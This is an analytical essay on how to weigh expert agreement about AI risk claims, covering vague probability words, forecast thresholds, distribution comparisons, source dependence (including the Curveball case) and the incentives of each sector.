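If a journalist asks only whether AI can imitate a relative's voice, the analyst and the criminologist will both say yes, and the journalist may write that industry and academia agree about the threat of voice cloning. But the analyst thinks the claimed losses are about 19 times as likely as the criminologist does.

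The words "assuming that the steps above it hold" matter in these questions because they keep experts from counting the same doubt twice. If an expert doubts that criminals will adopt voice cloning only because it may not work better than old methods, their answer on uplift already includes that doubt. Counting it again under use would make the final figure too low.

Policy differs from the other steps because it depends on costs and values as well as facts, so groups that share a forecast can still disagree about what to do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note that debates about AI and the economy often merge three questions: how capable AI will become, what that will do to the economy, and what governments should do about it. They put each question separately to academic economists,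 AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year, but only 13.7% of the economists supported a government job guarantee, a policy that the public favoured.

The same gap appears in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues conclude that their findings point toward "urgent, concrete action" and recommend instruments such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. Their panel of 272 experts rated governments and regulators as highly responsible for dealing with most of the risks. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not ask the panel which measures would work or what the side effects would be, so it would be wrong to cite the experts as supporters of mandatory insurance.

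### Words that mean different things to different people

Experts may also appear to agree because they have all accepted the same vague wording. In March 1951, for example, the CIA's Board of National Estimates reported that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the Board had in mind. Kent said about 65 percent, which startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. Kent then asked the other Board members. They had all agreed to the wording, but their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

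Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12. They wanted to keep "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with an adjective such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. They also argued, and Kent admitted, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

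Later survey results partly support both sides. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports the percentages that 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers assigned to such phrases. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Almost certainly" met that standard, with 99% of the analysts within 10 points of 90%, and so did "probably". "Possibly", "might", "could" and "serious possibility" did not. The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two separate peaks.

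These results matter for AI because so many warnings use the word "could". Among the analysts, the most common reading of "could" was 50%, but only 60% of them gave a figure within 10 points of that. Suppose an executive, a professor and an official all agree that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. One may mean that it's as likely as not, and another only that nothing rules it out.

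People often misread probability words even when a glossary defines them. On the official scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official values were, even when they could look up the scale. They did better when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team later found much the same across 24 countries. Surveys of experts should therefore put the numbers in the question. When an existing statement says only that something "could" happen, a reviewer should record it as an endorsement with no probability attached, instead of guessing one.

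### The 1956 radiation report

Experts sometimes know that they disagree and choose not to show it. For the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 report *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a panel of leading geneticists had to recommend a maximum acceptable radiation dose. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, examines how the panel weighed reaching a consensus against reporting its members' differences accurately.

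The geneticists disagreed substantially about what range of doses was safe, but the consensus statement they drafted concealed this. Beatty found two reasons for the concealment, which Miller summarises in *When is consensus knowledge based?* The geneticists worried that if they looked divided, physicists would claim authority over radiation safety. They also believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

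Neither reason has anything to do with what dose is safe. Miller calls this kind of agreement non-cognitive, because people are likely to reach it whether or not the agreed view is true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. The data and arguments in a report like this can still count as evidence, but the number of signatures adds nothing.

Miller follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert in treating a group's belief as a joint commitment, in which members agree to let a statement stand as the group's position. A member can then defend that position in public without personally believing it, and without lying.

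Beatty, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, observes that experts who disagree in public can try to keep the public's confidence by pointing to their track record. Experts with no track record, or a poor one, may have to play down their disagreements instead. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so experts on AI risk have the same reason to play down their disagreements, though they may not do so.

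The best safeguard is to find a record of what each member thought before the group began drafting. If none exists, readers can ask whether members voted, whether they could publish a dissent, and whether they shared a reason to look united.

### What thresholds do to the numbers

Numbers avoid the vagueness of "could", but they are comparable only if they refer to the same harm. The Delphi study and LEAP produced some of the most quotable figures of 2026, and the two sets appear very inconsistent. The LEAP figures come from its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and is summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

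| Panel | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Business as usual | 21% (mean) |
| Delphi | Same | 2030 | Practical precautions | 12% (mean) |
| LEAP | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% (median) |
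| LEAP | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | Slow AI progress | 1% (median) |
| LEAP | Same | 2050 | Rapid AI progress | 5% (median) |

The 62% and the 5% come from the same panel and have the same deadline, but the death threshold is 50 people for the first and roughly 800 million for the second. An infrastructure failure that killed 60 people would meet only the first threshold, so one person can consistently give both estimates. A single forecaster's estimates for a single cause would conflict only if the forecaster rated a larger harm as more probable than a smaller one, or the same harm as less probable by a later deadline.

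The Delphi outcome also joins its harms with "or", so an expert who thinks a $100 billion loss is far more likely than a million deaths will give it a probability that depends almost entirely on the financial loss. The 21% is therefore not the panel's estimate of the chance that AI weapons or cyberattacks will kill a million people. The outcome also covers intangible harms such as global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues warn that these may not be equivalent to a million deaths, and that different experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe.

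It isn't even clear that the losses must come from one incident. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event" on this scale. But Saeri and colleagues asked about the severity of harm over five years, and their rating scale gives the $100 billion simply as financial loss. Some experts may have added up many smaller losses. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. Five such years would exceed $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of that total.

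The deadlines can be brought closer together. LEAP's median expert thought that if a major AI-driven event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. That implies a probability of roughly

**0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%**

by 2031. The calculation is rough, because multiplying two medians need not give the median of the products. The result is lower than the Delphi study's 21%, which may seem odd, since LEAP's question allowed a year more, counted far fewer deaths and included every kind of AI-driven event. The Delphi study's intangible harms and possible running totals could explain some of the difference. So could its volunteers, who may have been unusually worried.

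Another likely reason is that the Delphi figure is a mean. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for it, which describes the uncertainty in the mean, not the range of opinion. If the mean includes all 84 people who rated this risk, an interval that wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points. Since nobody can answer below zero, that much spread around 21% suggests many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, if three-quarters of the panel said 5% and a quarter said 69%, the mean would be 21% and the standard deviation 28 points, but the median would be only 5%. The real answers surely took more than two values, but a few high ones could have raised the mean in the same way.

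Estimates look more alike when the questions are more similar. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%. LEAP's median expert gave a catastrophe on that scale a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

Small details of wording can matter as much as the size of the harm. LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Two people could agree on the facts of that order and still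 give opposite answers when asked whether a government had restricted an AI model.

### Comparing whole distributions

Once the sectors have answered the same question, the usual next step is to compare their medians, which can be badly misleading. Suppose 20 academics and 20 people from industry rate a risk claim from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely):

| Sector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median | Mean |
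|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 0 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Industry | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 3.0 |

The medians for academia and industry match, and so do the means. But most of the academics think the claim is about as likely as not, while the people in industry are split into two opposed camps. Saying that industry thinks the claim is a toss-up would be accurate for only two of the 20 people in that group.

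A consensus rule detects this. The stricter version of the Delphi study's rule requires 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be on it. Academia passes, with 100% and 70%, and industry fails, with 20% and 10%. To test for agreement across sectors, an organiser could require every sector to pass separately and their medians to be no more than one point apart.

The organiser should choose the rule for consensus before seeing the answers, because someone who chooses it afterwards can often decide whether the answers count as a consensus. For example, a question with 55% of its ratings on the median would pass under the Delphi paper's 50% minimum but fail under its 60% minimum.

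The rule also makes consensus easier to reach for some answers than for others. When Saeri and colleagues applied it to ratings of how vulnerable different groups were to AI risks, 81% of the results with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Experts may agree most about who is highly vulnerable, as the researchers infer, but part of the difference comes from arithmetic. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, about half the ratings must be 5 and the rest can only be lower. If the median is 3, fewer ratings need to match it, and the rest can fall on either side.

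Probabilities need a scale based on ratios. On an ordinary percentage scale, 0.1% and 5% look close together, but the second is 50 times the first. Five bands work reasonably well: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%. Each sector's 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles are also worth reporting, as is the share of its members whose estimates exceed whatever probability would justify action.

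A simple way to compare the two sectors' distributions is to take the smaller share at each rating and add these up. In the example, the shares overlap by 5% at a rating of 2, 10% at 3 and 5% at 4, for a total of 20%. Identical distributions would overlap by 100%.

Yet the sectors can overlap completely without any agreement on the claim. If the academics had split the same way as industry, the overlap would have been 100%, but neither sector would have had a settled view. Karger and colleagues found a milder version of this in their economic forecasts, where differences between the groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Knowing whether someone worked at an AI company or a university therefore told you little about their forecast. This is useful evidence that employers did not determine opinion, but reporting it as a consensus would be wrong.

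The idea behind the comparison is that the total variance of the answers, a measure of how far they spread, has two parts:

**total variance = average variance within sectors + variance of the sector means**

The sectors must be of equal size, or weighted by size. For the ratings above, the variance is 0.3 in academia and 3.3 in industry, so the average within-sector variance is 1.8. The sector means are the same, so the variance between sectors is zero. Someone could truthfully report that none of the disagreement is between the sectors, even though academics share a view and people in industry don't.

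Karger and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to find which step of the argument divided their experts. They asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. This let them separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy. The second kind was much larger for long-run outcomes. In the forecasts of how many Americans will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement between experts about AI's effects made up about 52% of the total variance, and disagreement about the pace of progress made up less than 1%. Nearly all the rest was the experts' own uncertainty.

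They also found that economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, while their forecasts for a world of rapid progress varied much more. Experts who think an extreme scenario is unlikely can give similar overall forecasts without agreeing about what would happen in it. For a risk claim, the extreme scenario is often the one that matters. These forecasts are about economics, though, and the balance between capability and effects may be different for weapons or loss of control.

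### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Researchers often compare two groups with a significance test and report "no significant difference". This means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, so readers are mistaken when they take the result to mean that the groups agree.

Suppose 50% of the Delphi study's academics and 60% of its frontier company employees endorsed a claim. With a 35-point margin of error for the difference between those two groups, true support could be anywhere from 25 points higher among academics to 45 points higher among employees. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that the two groups think alike. In this sense, small samples make agreement look more common than it is, because significant differences are harder to find when fewer people are asked.

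Showing agreement requires an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher decides in advance how large a gap would still count as agreement, say 15 points, and then checks whether the whole range of plausible gaps falls within that limit. Even if the two samples gave identical percentages, the margin of error would have to be below 15 points, which takes about 90 people in each sector:

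**100 × √(1/90 + 1/90) ≈ 14.9**

Any observed difference raises the number of respondents needed. Hardly any survey of AI experts has 90 officials, so most claims that government and academia agree cannot meet this standard and have to rest on the reasons people give.

The test also applies only to the figure the researcher chooses. In the example of the 20 academics and the 20 people from industry, the two means are equal, so comparing averages would not reveal that industry had split in two.

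### Pooled results

A panel with members from every sector can give a result that does not show what each sector thinks. The trade publication IDM, in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), reported the Delphi study's finding on catastrophic risks and said that the panel came from academia, industry, government and civil society. Both statements are true, but a reader could easily conclude from them that all four sectors think catastrophe is at least 10% likely for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues do not report that, and even their supplement does not break down the severity ratings by affiliation.

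The averages could hide disagreement between sectors. The officials and frontier company employees together make up only 9.3% of the participants whose type of employer is known. If all 21 of them had rated an item at the opposite end of the scale from everyone else, the panel could still have met the requirement that 90% of ratings fall within one point of the median. There is no sign that this happened, but the pooled result could not have shown it.

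The panel also did not share a clear order of priorities. When Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

The researchers have made their data public, so someone could try to calculate the missing breakdown, but for weapons and cyberattacks there were probably too few officials and frontier company employees for a meaningful average. LEAP has enough people in industry and academia for a rough comparison, but the institute's summary of the ninth survey combines them into one "median expert". The summary does allow a narrower comparison, between experts and superforecasters. On the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. The experts and superforecasters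 answered the same question, with the same threshold and deadline, so their similar medians are better evidence of agreement than anything in the pooled Delphi averages.

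## Finding out whether the sectors rely on the same sources

Two groups that answer the same question may both have taken their answer from the same report. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar medians for a major AI-driven event by 2050, but many of them probably followed the same incidents and read the same published tests. The naive calculation, in which four endorsements raised a claim's probability from 20% to 95%, assumed that the sectors shared no sources. How far the 95% should fall depends on what each speaker did with the shared source before agreeing with it.

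### Followers who repeat and followers who check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A layperson who hears the guru and then a thousand followers has heard only one opinion. The same goes for a rumour that reaches someone through four people who all accepted it uncritically.

Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. Suppose X endorses a claim and Y then agrees. The ratio for both endorsements together is the ratio for X's alone, multiplied by

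**P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is false)**

A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who agrees with X 80% of the time in either case also adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

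By this test, someone who depends on X can still add evidence. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth but checks it first and catches half of her mistakes. If he never rejects a correct answer, he always agrees when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If an expert's endorsement has a ratio of 3, adding such a checker raises the total to 6, while adding a fully independent expert with the same ratio of 3 would raise it to 9.

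Two philosophers think Goldman's principle gives too little weight to the agreement of people who follow others' opinions. David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle is not true in general. In his weather example, which Alves and Posselt recount in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, people who know nothing about meteorology follow a forecaster because they know her record. They may be good judges of forecasters despite being poor forecasters themselves, so their trust is evidence that she is reliable. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, accepts the argument for climate science because climate scientists are well placed to know which colleagues deserve trust, even if most of them took their view from a few.

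Jennifer Lackey replies that followers' agreement adds support if they assess the source, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know, even when their belief rests completely on the source. She accepts that followers who simply repeat the source add nothing. But she doesn't think they show that agreement from dependent experts never adds support, because someone who repeats a source uncritically is too irrational to count as an expert's equal.

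The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Goldman allows that Y may hear X's reasons and agree only after thinking of objections that X never considered and answering them. Barnett reconciles the two sides by asking whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. If a government institute would have objected publicly on finding a lab's methods poor, its endorsement adds evidence. If it summarises whatever the labs publish, anyone could have predicted the endorsement. If the institute has already announced that it trusts the lab's methods, that announcement is the evidence, and a later endorsement of a particular result adds nothing.

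People's judgments can also be dependent even if the people have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. If nobody ever misapplies the method, they will all be wrong about the same chickens, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's judgment. Similarly, if four laboratories run the same benchmark on the same AI model, any flaw in the benchmark affects all four results. Repeating the test is useful only for catching mistakes that a laboratory made in running it.

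Unpredictability alone doesn't make an opinion informative. Suppose Chad tosses a coin to decide whether to copy Anna or Beth. Nobody can predict his answer, but once theirs are known, his could reveal only how the coin landed. Likewise, a columnist who repeats a lab's view one week and a safety institute's the next adds no evidence beyond what those two sources provide.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that someone who knows nothing about the links between experts can reasonably assume there are none until contrary evidence turns up. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person even when they don't influence each other. Goldman's position seems safer for AI, where a few companies hold most of the direct evidence about the newest models.

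### How readers treat repeated sources

Ordinary readers often fail to make this adjustment. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts. A second read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

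The researchers ran four more experiments of the same size. This table shows how many points higher the ratings were than those of the people who read only one article on each side:

| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source, four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Japan again, but participants had to identify the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
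| Japan again, counting only people who had said separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Most participants could pick out the sources they had seen, so inattention doesn't explain the results. In the fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable than repetition of one source, yet their ratings showed no significant difference between the two. That result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares groups of about 40 people and a gap of 6 points could be real. The third experiment also showed participants partly discounting repetition once the researchers removed the most extreme answers.

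Readers did much better with the bear sighting. They seemed to understand that four reports of it were still only one piece of evidence, but they didn't seem to apply this to four reports of one expert's economic forecast. Yousif and colleagues suggest that readers may assume journalists choose well-qualified experts, which is Coady's point about followers who are good judges. The student essays were meant to rule this out, but a reader could still assume the students chose the most persuasive source. Most AI risk claims are more like the economic forecast than the bear sighting.

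### Curveball

Intelligence agencies made a similar mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, a joint assessment by the US agencies stated that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. A British government dossier had made a similar claim the month before. In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated the claim to the United Nations Security Council and cited four human sources.

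The most important of the four was Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly a hundred of them to other agencies. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the American intelligence on the mobile plants came from him, and that he had made it up. He admitted the fabrication to *The Guardian* in 2011.

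The other three sources gave the story much less support than three sources normally would. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator, but his reporting stayed in circulation. Several agencies in more than one country had relied largely on Curveball for their claims about the mobile plants. They had other evidence for their beliefs about Iraq's nuclear and chemical programmes, so he was not responsible for the whole case for war.

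Analysts assessed his account and found it detailed and technically plausible. This gave their agreement little extra weight, although it might seem to count for something on Lackey's view. A trained engineer can invent a plausible plant, so a good lie passes a plausibility check almost as readily as the truth, and Goldman's fraction was therefore close to one. Questioning him in person would have been a better test, but the Germans did not let American intelligence officers do so until 2004.

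### The effective number of sources

Opinions in different sectors usually overlap only partly. The effective number of sources is the number of fully independent opinions that would provide the same amount of information. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

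The formula follows from what happens when people average estimates. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, their errors all have the same variance v, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. If m experts were fully independent, the variance would be v ÷ m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives

**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)**

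For four sectors with r = 0.6, this is 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 4 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.43. Independent likelihood ratios multiply, so if each sector's endorsement has a ratio of 3, the total is 3 to the power of 1.43, which is about 4.8. The naive calculation gave 3⁴ = 81. Starting again from odds of 1 to 4, the results for different correlations are:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of sources | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
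|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 15.6 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1.82 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 4.8 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 3.6 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 43% |

The formula is exact when the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and every pair has the same correlation. *Tell Me Why* (2025), a paper on rewarding experts for explaining themselves, derives the same result for likelihood ratios. It divides the sum of the experts' log likelihood ratios by 1 + (n − 1)r. The formula is only a guide for simple endorsements, because these are yes-or-no answers and some pairs of sectors are more closely linked than others. Clemen and Winkler thought the normal case should often be a reasonable approximation.

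As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives. With r = 0.6, the ceiling is 1.67. Adding a hundred more experts of the same kind to the original four raises the effective number only from 1.43 to 1.66, while adding one expert whose errors are independent of theirs raises it to 2.43. Someone with a limited budget for canvassing should therefore look for a person with different evidence, even if that takes longer than collecting another fifty signatures.

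The correlation in the formula, r, is between the experts' errors. Their opinions can agree often simply because the experts are good. Two fully independent experts who are each right five times out of six will agree on 72% of yes-or-no questions. To estimate r properly, a researcher needs past questions with known answers, to check whether the experts tended to miss in the same direction. Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes, so r for AI risk is a matter of judgement, and it is more honest to report a range. If r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the combined ratio for the four endorsements ranges from 7.4 down to 3.6.

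### When all four may be repeating one source

Sometimes it is unclear whether a common source exists. The four sectors may have reached their views separately, or all may be repeating one lab's report. A copying model accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over the two possibilities.

Take a 50% chance that all four repeat one source. As before, a source endorses the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the sectors are copying, they all endorse whenever the source does. If they are independent, all four have to endorse it separately. So the probability that all four endorse the claim is:

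- if it is true, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 0.3 + 0.0648 = 0.3648
- if it is false, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.1 + 0.0008 = 0.1008

The likelihood ratio is 0.3648 ÷ 0.1008, or about 3.6. With a 10% chance of copying, the same steps give 0.17664 ÷ 0.02144, or about 8.2. Even a 1% chance brings the ratio down from 81 to 37.

Even a small chance of copying matters because, on these numbers, four independent experts would all endorse the same false claim only 0.16% of the time, whereas a single source endorses a false claim 20% of the time. So if all four sectors have endorsed a false claim, copying is by far the most likely explanation. If the chance of copying was 10% beforehand, it would now be 93%.

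If an afternoon of checking references lowers the chance of a common source from 10% to 1%, the weight of the agreement in this model rises from 8.2 to 37, even with no new experts.

### Links between the AI sectors

Access to models is the link between sectors most particular to AI. An outside evaluator or government institute can test an unreleased model only if the company allows it, and the company may also decide which version they test, for how long, and what they may publish. An institute that runs its own tests still produces new evidence. But if the company supplied a version that behaves differently from the one it later releases, the company's and the institute's results will be wrong in the same direction. The employee-level access that Amodei and Altman promised to evaluators would make the evaluators' findings better informed but also tie the evaluators more closely to the companies.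 Differences in detail are a useful sign of independence. The British AI Security Institute's assessment of Anthropic's Mythos model was more measured than the company's account, which would be unlikely if the institute's staff had simply repeated what they were told.

Shared funders are harder to see. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, helped fund LEAP. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has funded a policy centre at Georgetown University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, so its grants have reached industry, academia and independent groups. Two groups with the same funder can still have different evidence, but the connection matters if the funder chose people who already held similar views or if the groups used the same data. LEAP partly tested this by reweighting for ties to effective altruism, and the main results held up.

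Staff carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anyone who collected statements from all these organisations might count some of his ideas three times. But a former lab employee may know where the lab's tests are weak, and so be better than an outsider at catching its mistakes.

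Lists of signatories and authors also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and so did Amodei, long before he wrote his essay on swarms. The three documents differ in content but don't represent three separate groups of people. Comparing the names takes a few minutes and is worth doing before any other check.

Finally, reports cite each other. A lab publishes a test result, an international report includes it, a ministry cites the international report, and the lab then cites the ministry's concern as confirmation. Some of the best-known claims about biological risk have passed along such chains. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on why adding more AI agents need not add evidence, describes a similar problem in networks of estimators. An estimator gets its own information back, hidden inside another estimate,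 counts it again and becomes overconfident.

A shared mistake can show that sources are connected when their references don't. An article that still gives LEAP's 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress has almost certainly drawn on the uncorrected report, directly or through someone else, even if it cites nothing. A shared error is stronger evidence of a common source than a shared correct claim, because writers seldom make the same odd error independently.

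### Tracing each opinion to its first evidence

The aim is to count origins instead of speakers. An origin is the point where someone observed or worked out something new, such as an experiment, an incident log, a dataset or an original argument. The tracing can go in this order:

1. Trace each step of the risk claim separately. A lab's capability test may be the origin of everyone's view on capability and have no bearing on whether criminals will use the model.
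2. List the evidence that each speaker gives. If a speaker gives none, ask for it. *Tell Me Why* shows that explanations are most useful when experts' information partly overlaps, because they let the listener separate the shared part from the rest.
3. Follow every citation to the document it cites, and keep going until you reach an origin. Press releases, summaries and literature reviews are usually stops along the way.
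4. For each origin, note who produced it, on which model, by what method and with whose permission. Two experiments on the same model with the same benchmark are closer to one origin than to two.
5. For each speaker who relied on someone else's evidence, find out what they checked, whether the check could have exposed an error, and whether they would have said so.
6. If the trail ends in confidential material, record the origin as unknown. It may be new evidence, or it may be the same lab report under a classification stamp.

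An invented example shows how this changes the count. Suppose four sectors all endorse the claim that chatbots persuade voters better than human canvassers do. The likelihood ratios in the table are judgements, and each assumes that the reader already knows about the rows above it:

| Speaker | What the opinion rests on | New origin? | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own experiment with volunteers | Yes | 3 |
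| Government institute | A fresh analysis of the company's data | No, but it could have exposed errors | 1.5 |
| Professor | A separate experiment on the same chatbot | Yes | 2.5 |
| Nonprofit | The company's press release | No | 1 |

Multiplying the four speakers' ratios gives 3 × 1.5 × 2.5 × 1, or about 11, which would raise a claim's probability from 20% to 74%. The four speakers rely on only two original sources. The institute gets some credit for its analysis, as Coady and Lackey would want, so its ratio is 1.5. The nonprofit gets none, so its ratio is 1. The professor's ratio is 2.5 rather than 3 because both experiments used the same chatbot, which may be unusually persuasive.

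### When experts should agree

Agreement that rests on a common source can still be good evidence for a claim. If good evidence is public, competent experts will read it and most of them will reach the same conclusion. Suppose a careful published experiment has a likelihood ratio of 50. If a hundred experts have all read it, each may add little to what the others have said, but the experiment alone would still raise the probability of a claim from 20% to 93%.

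Disagreement among specialists who have all read the same study would be more worrying than agreement. If half of them reject its conclusion, the study is probably weaker or harder to interpret than it looks.

The weight that shared evidence deserves depends partly on its variety. Miller argues that a consensus is more likely to reflect knowledge when it rests on several lines of evidence that seem to agree, such as laboratory results and population studies. The faults of one method are then unlikely to explain the results of another. It also matters whether anyone has tested the evidence. Miller cites a later argument by John Beatty, who studied the 1956 radiation report, that a consensus on a theory may show only that researchers trust one another's results. It therefore helps to ask who has been able to examine a shared source. Rival researchers can look for faults in a published dataset,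 and if they try and find none, their agreement is a good reason to trust it. An unpublished test of an unreleased model may be just as sound, but only the few people with access could have discovered any faults.

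## Allowing for what each sector gains by making the claim

Even people with separate sources can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth if each gains when others believe the claim. Asking what each speaker would say if the claim were false works better than ignoring everyone with a stake, which would leave almost nobody to ask.

The answer goes into the likelihood ratio. Suppose three people know equally much about a risk and endorse the claim with these invented probabilities:

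| Speaker | Endorses if true | Endorses if false | Ratio for an endorsement | Ratio for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gains if people believe it | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| Loses if people believe it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |

If the claim starts with a probability of 20%, an endorsement from the person who gains raises it only to 24%, while one from the person who loses raises it to 60%. A refusal lowers it to 8% if it comes from the person who gains, but only to 16% if it comes from the person who loses. So someone with an interest in the claim can still provide useful evidence, but their answer is more informative when it goes against that interest.

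### The incentives in each sector

Most groups have reasons to affirm a serious AI risk and reasons to play it down:

| Group | Gains if people believe the claim | Gains if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Publicity for a powerful product, and rules that burden smaller rivals | Fewer rules, less liability, and customers who aren't scared off |
| Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | Little, unless they also sell safeguards | Freedom to publish models that they can't recall |
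| Chip makers | Some sales for defensive uses | More buyers and fewer export limits |
| Academics | Grants, attention and standing, if they study the risk | Standing, if they are known as sceptics or work on a competing problem |
| Government agencies | Bigger budgets, wider mandates, and less blame if the harm happens | Investment, and no blame for a false alarm |
| Nonprofits | Donations and progress on their mission, if they work on the risk | The same, if their mission is a different AI harm or faster progress |
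| Security vendors | Sales | A reputation for not crying wolf |

These are motives to look for, but a motive doesn't show that anyone acted on it. The table also shows why the type of employer alone is a poor guide to interest. Chip makers and security vendors are both in industry, but a frightening claim about AI hackers is bad for chip makers and good for security vendors.

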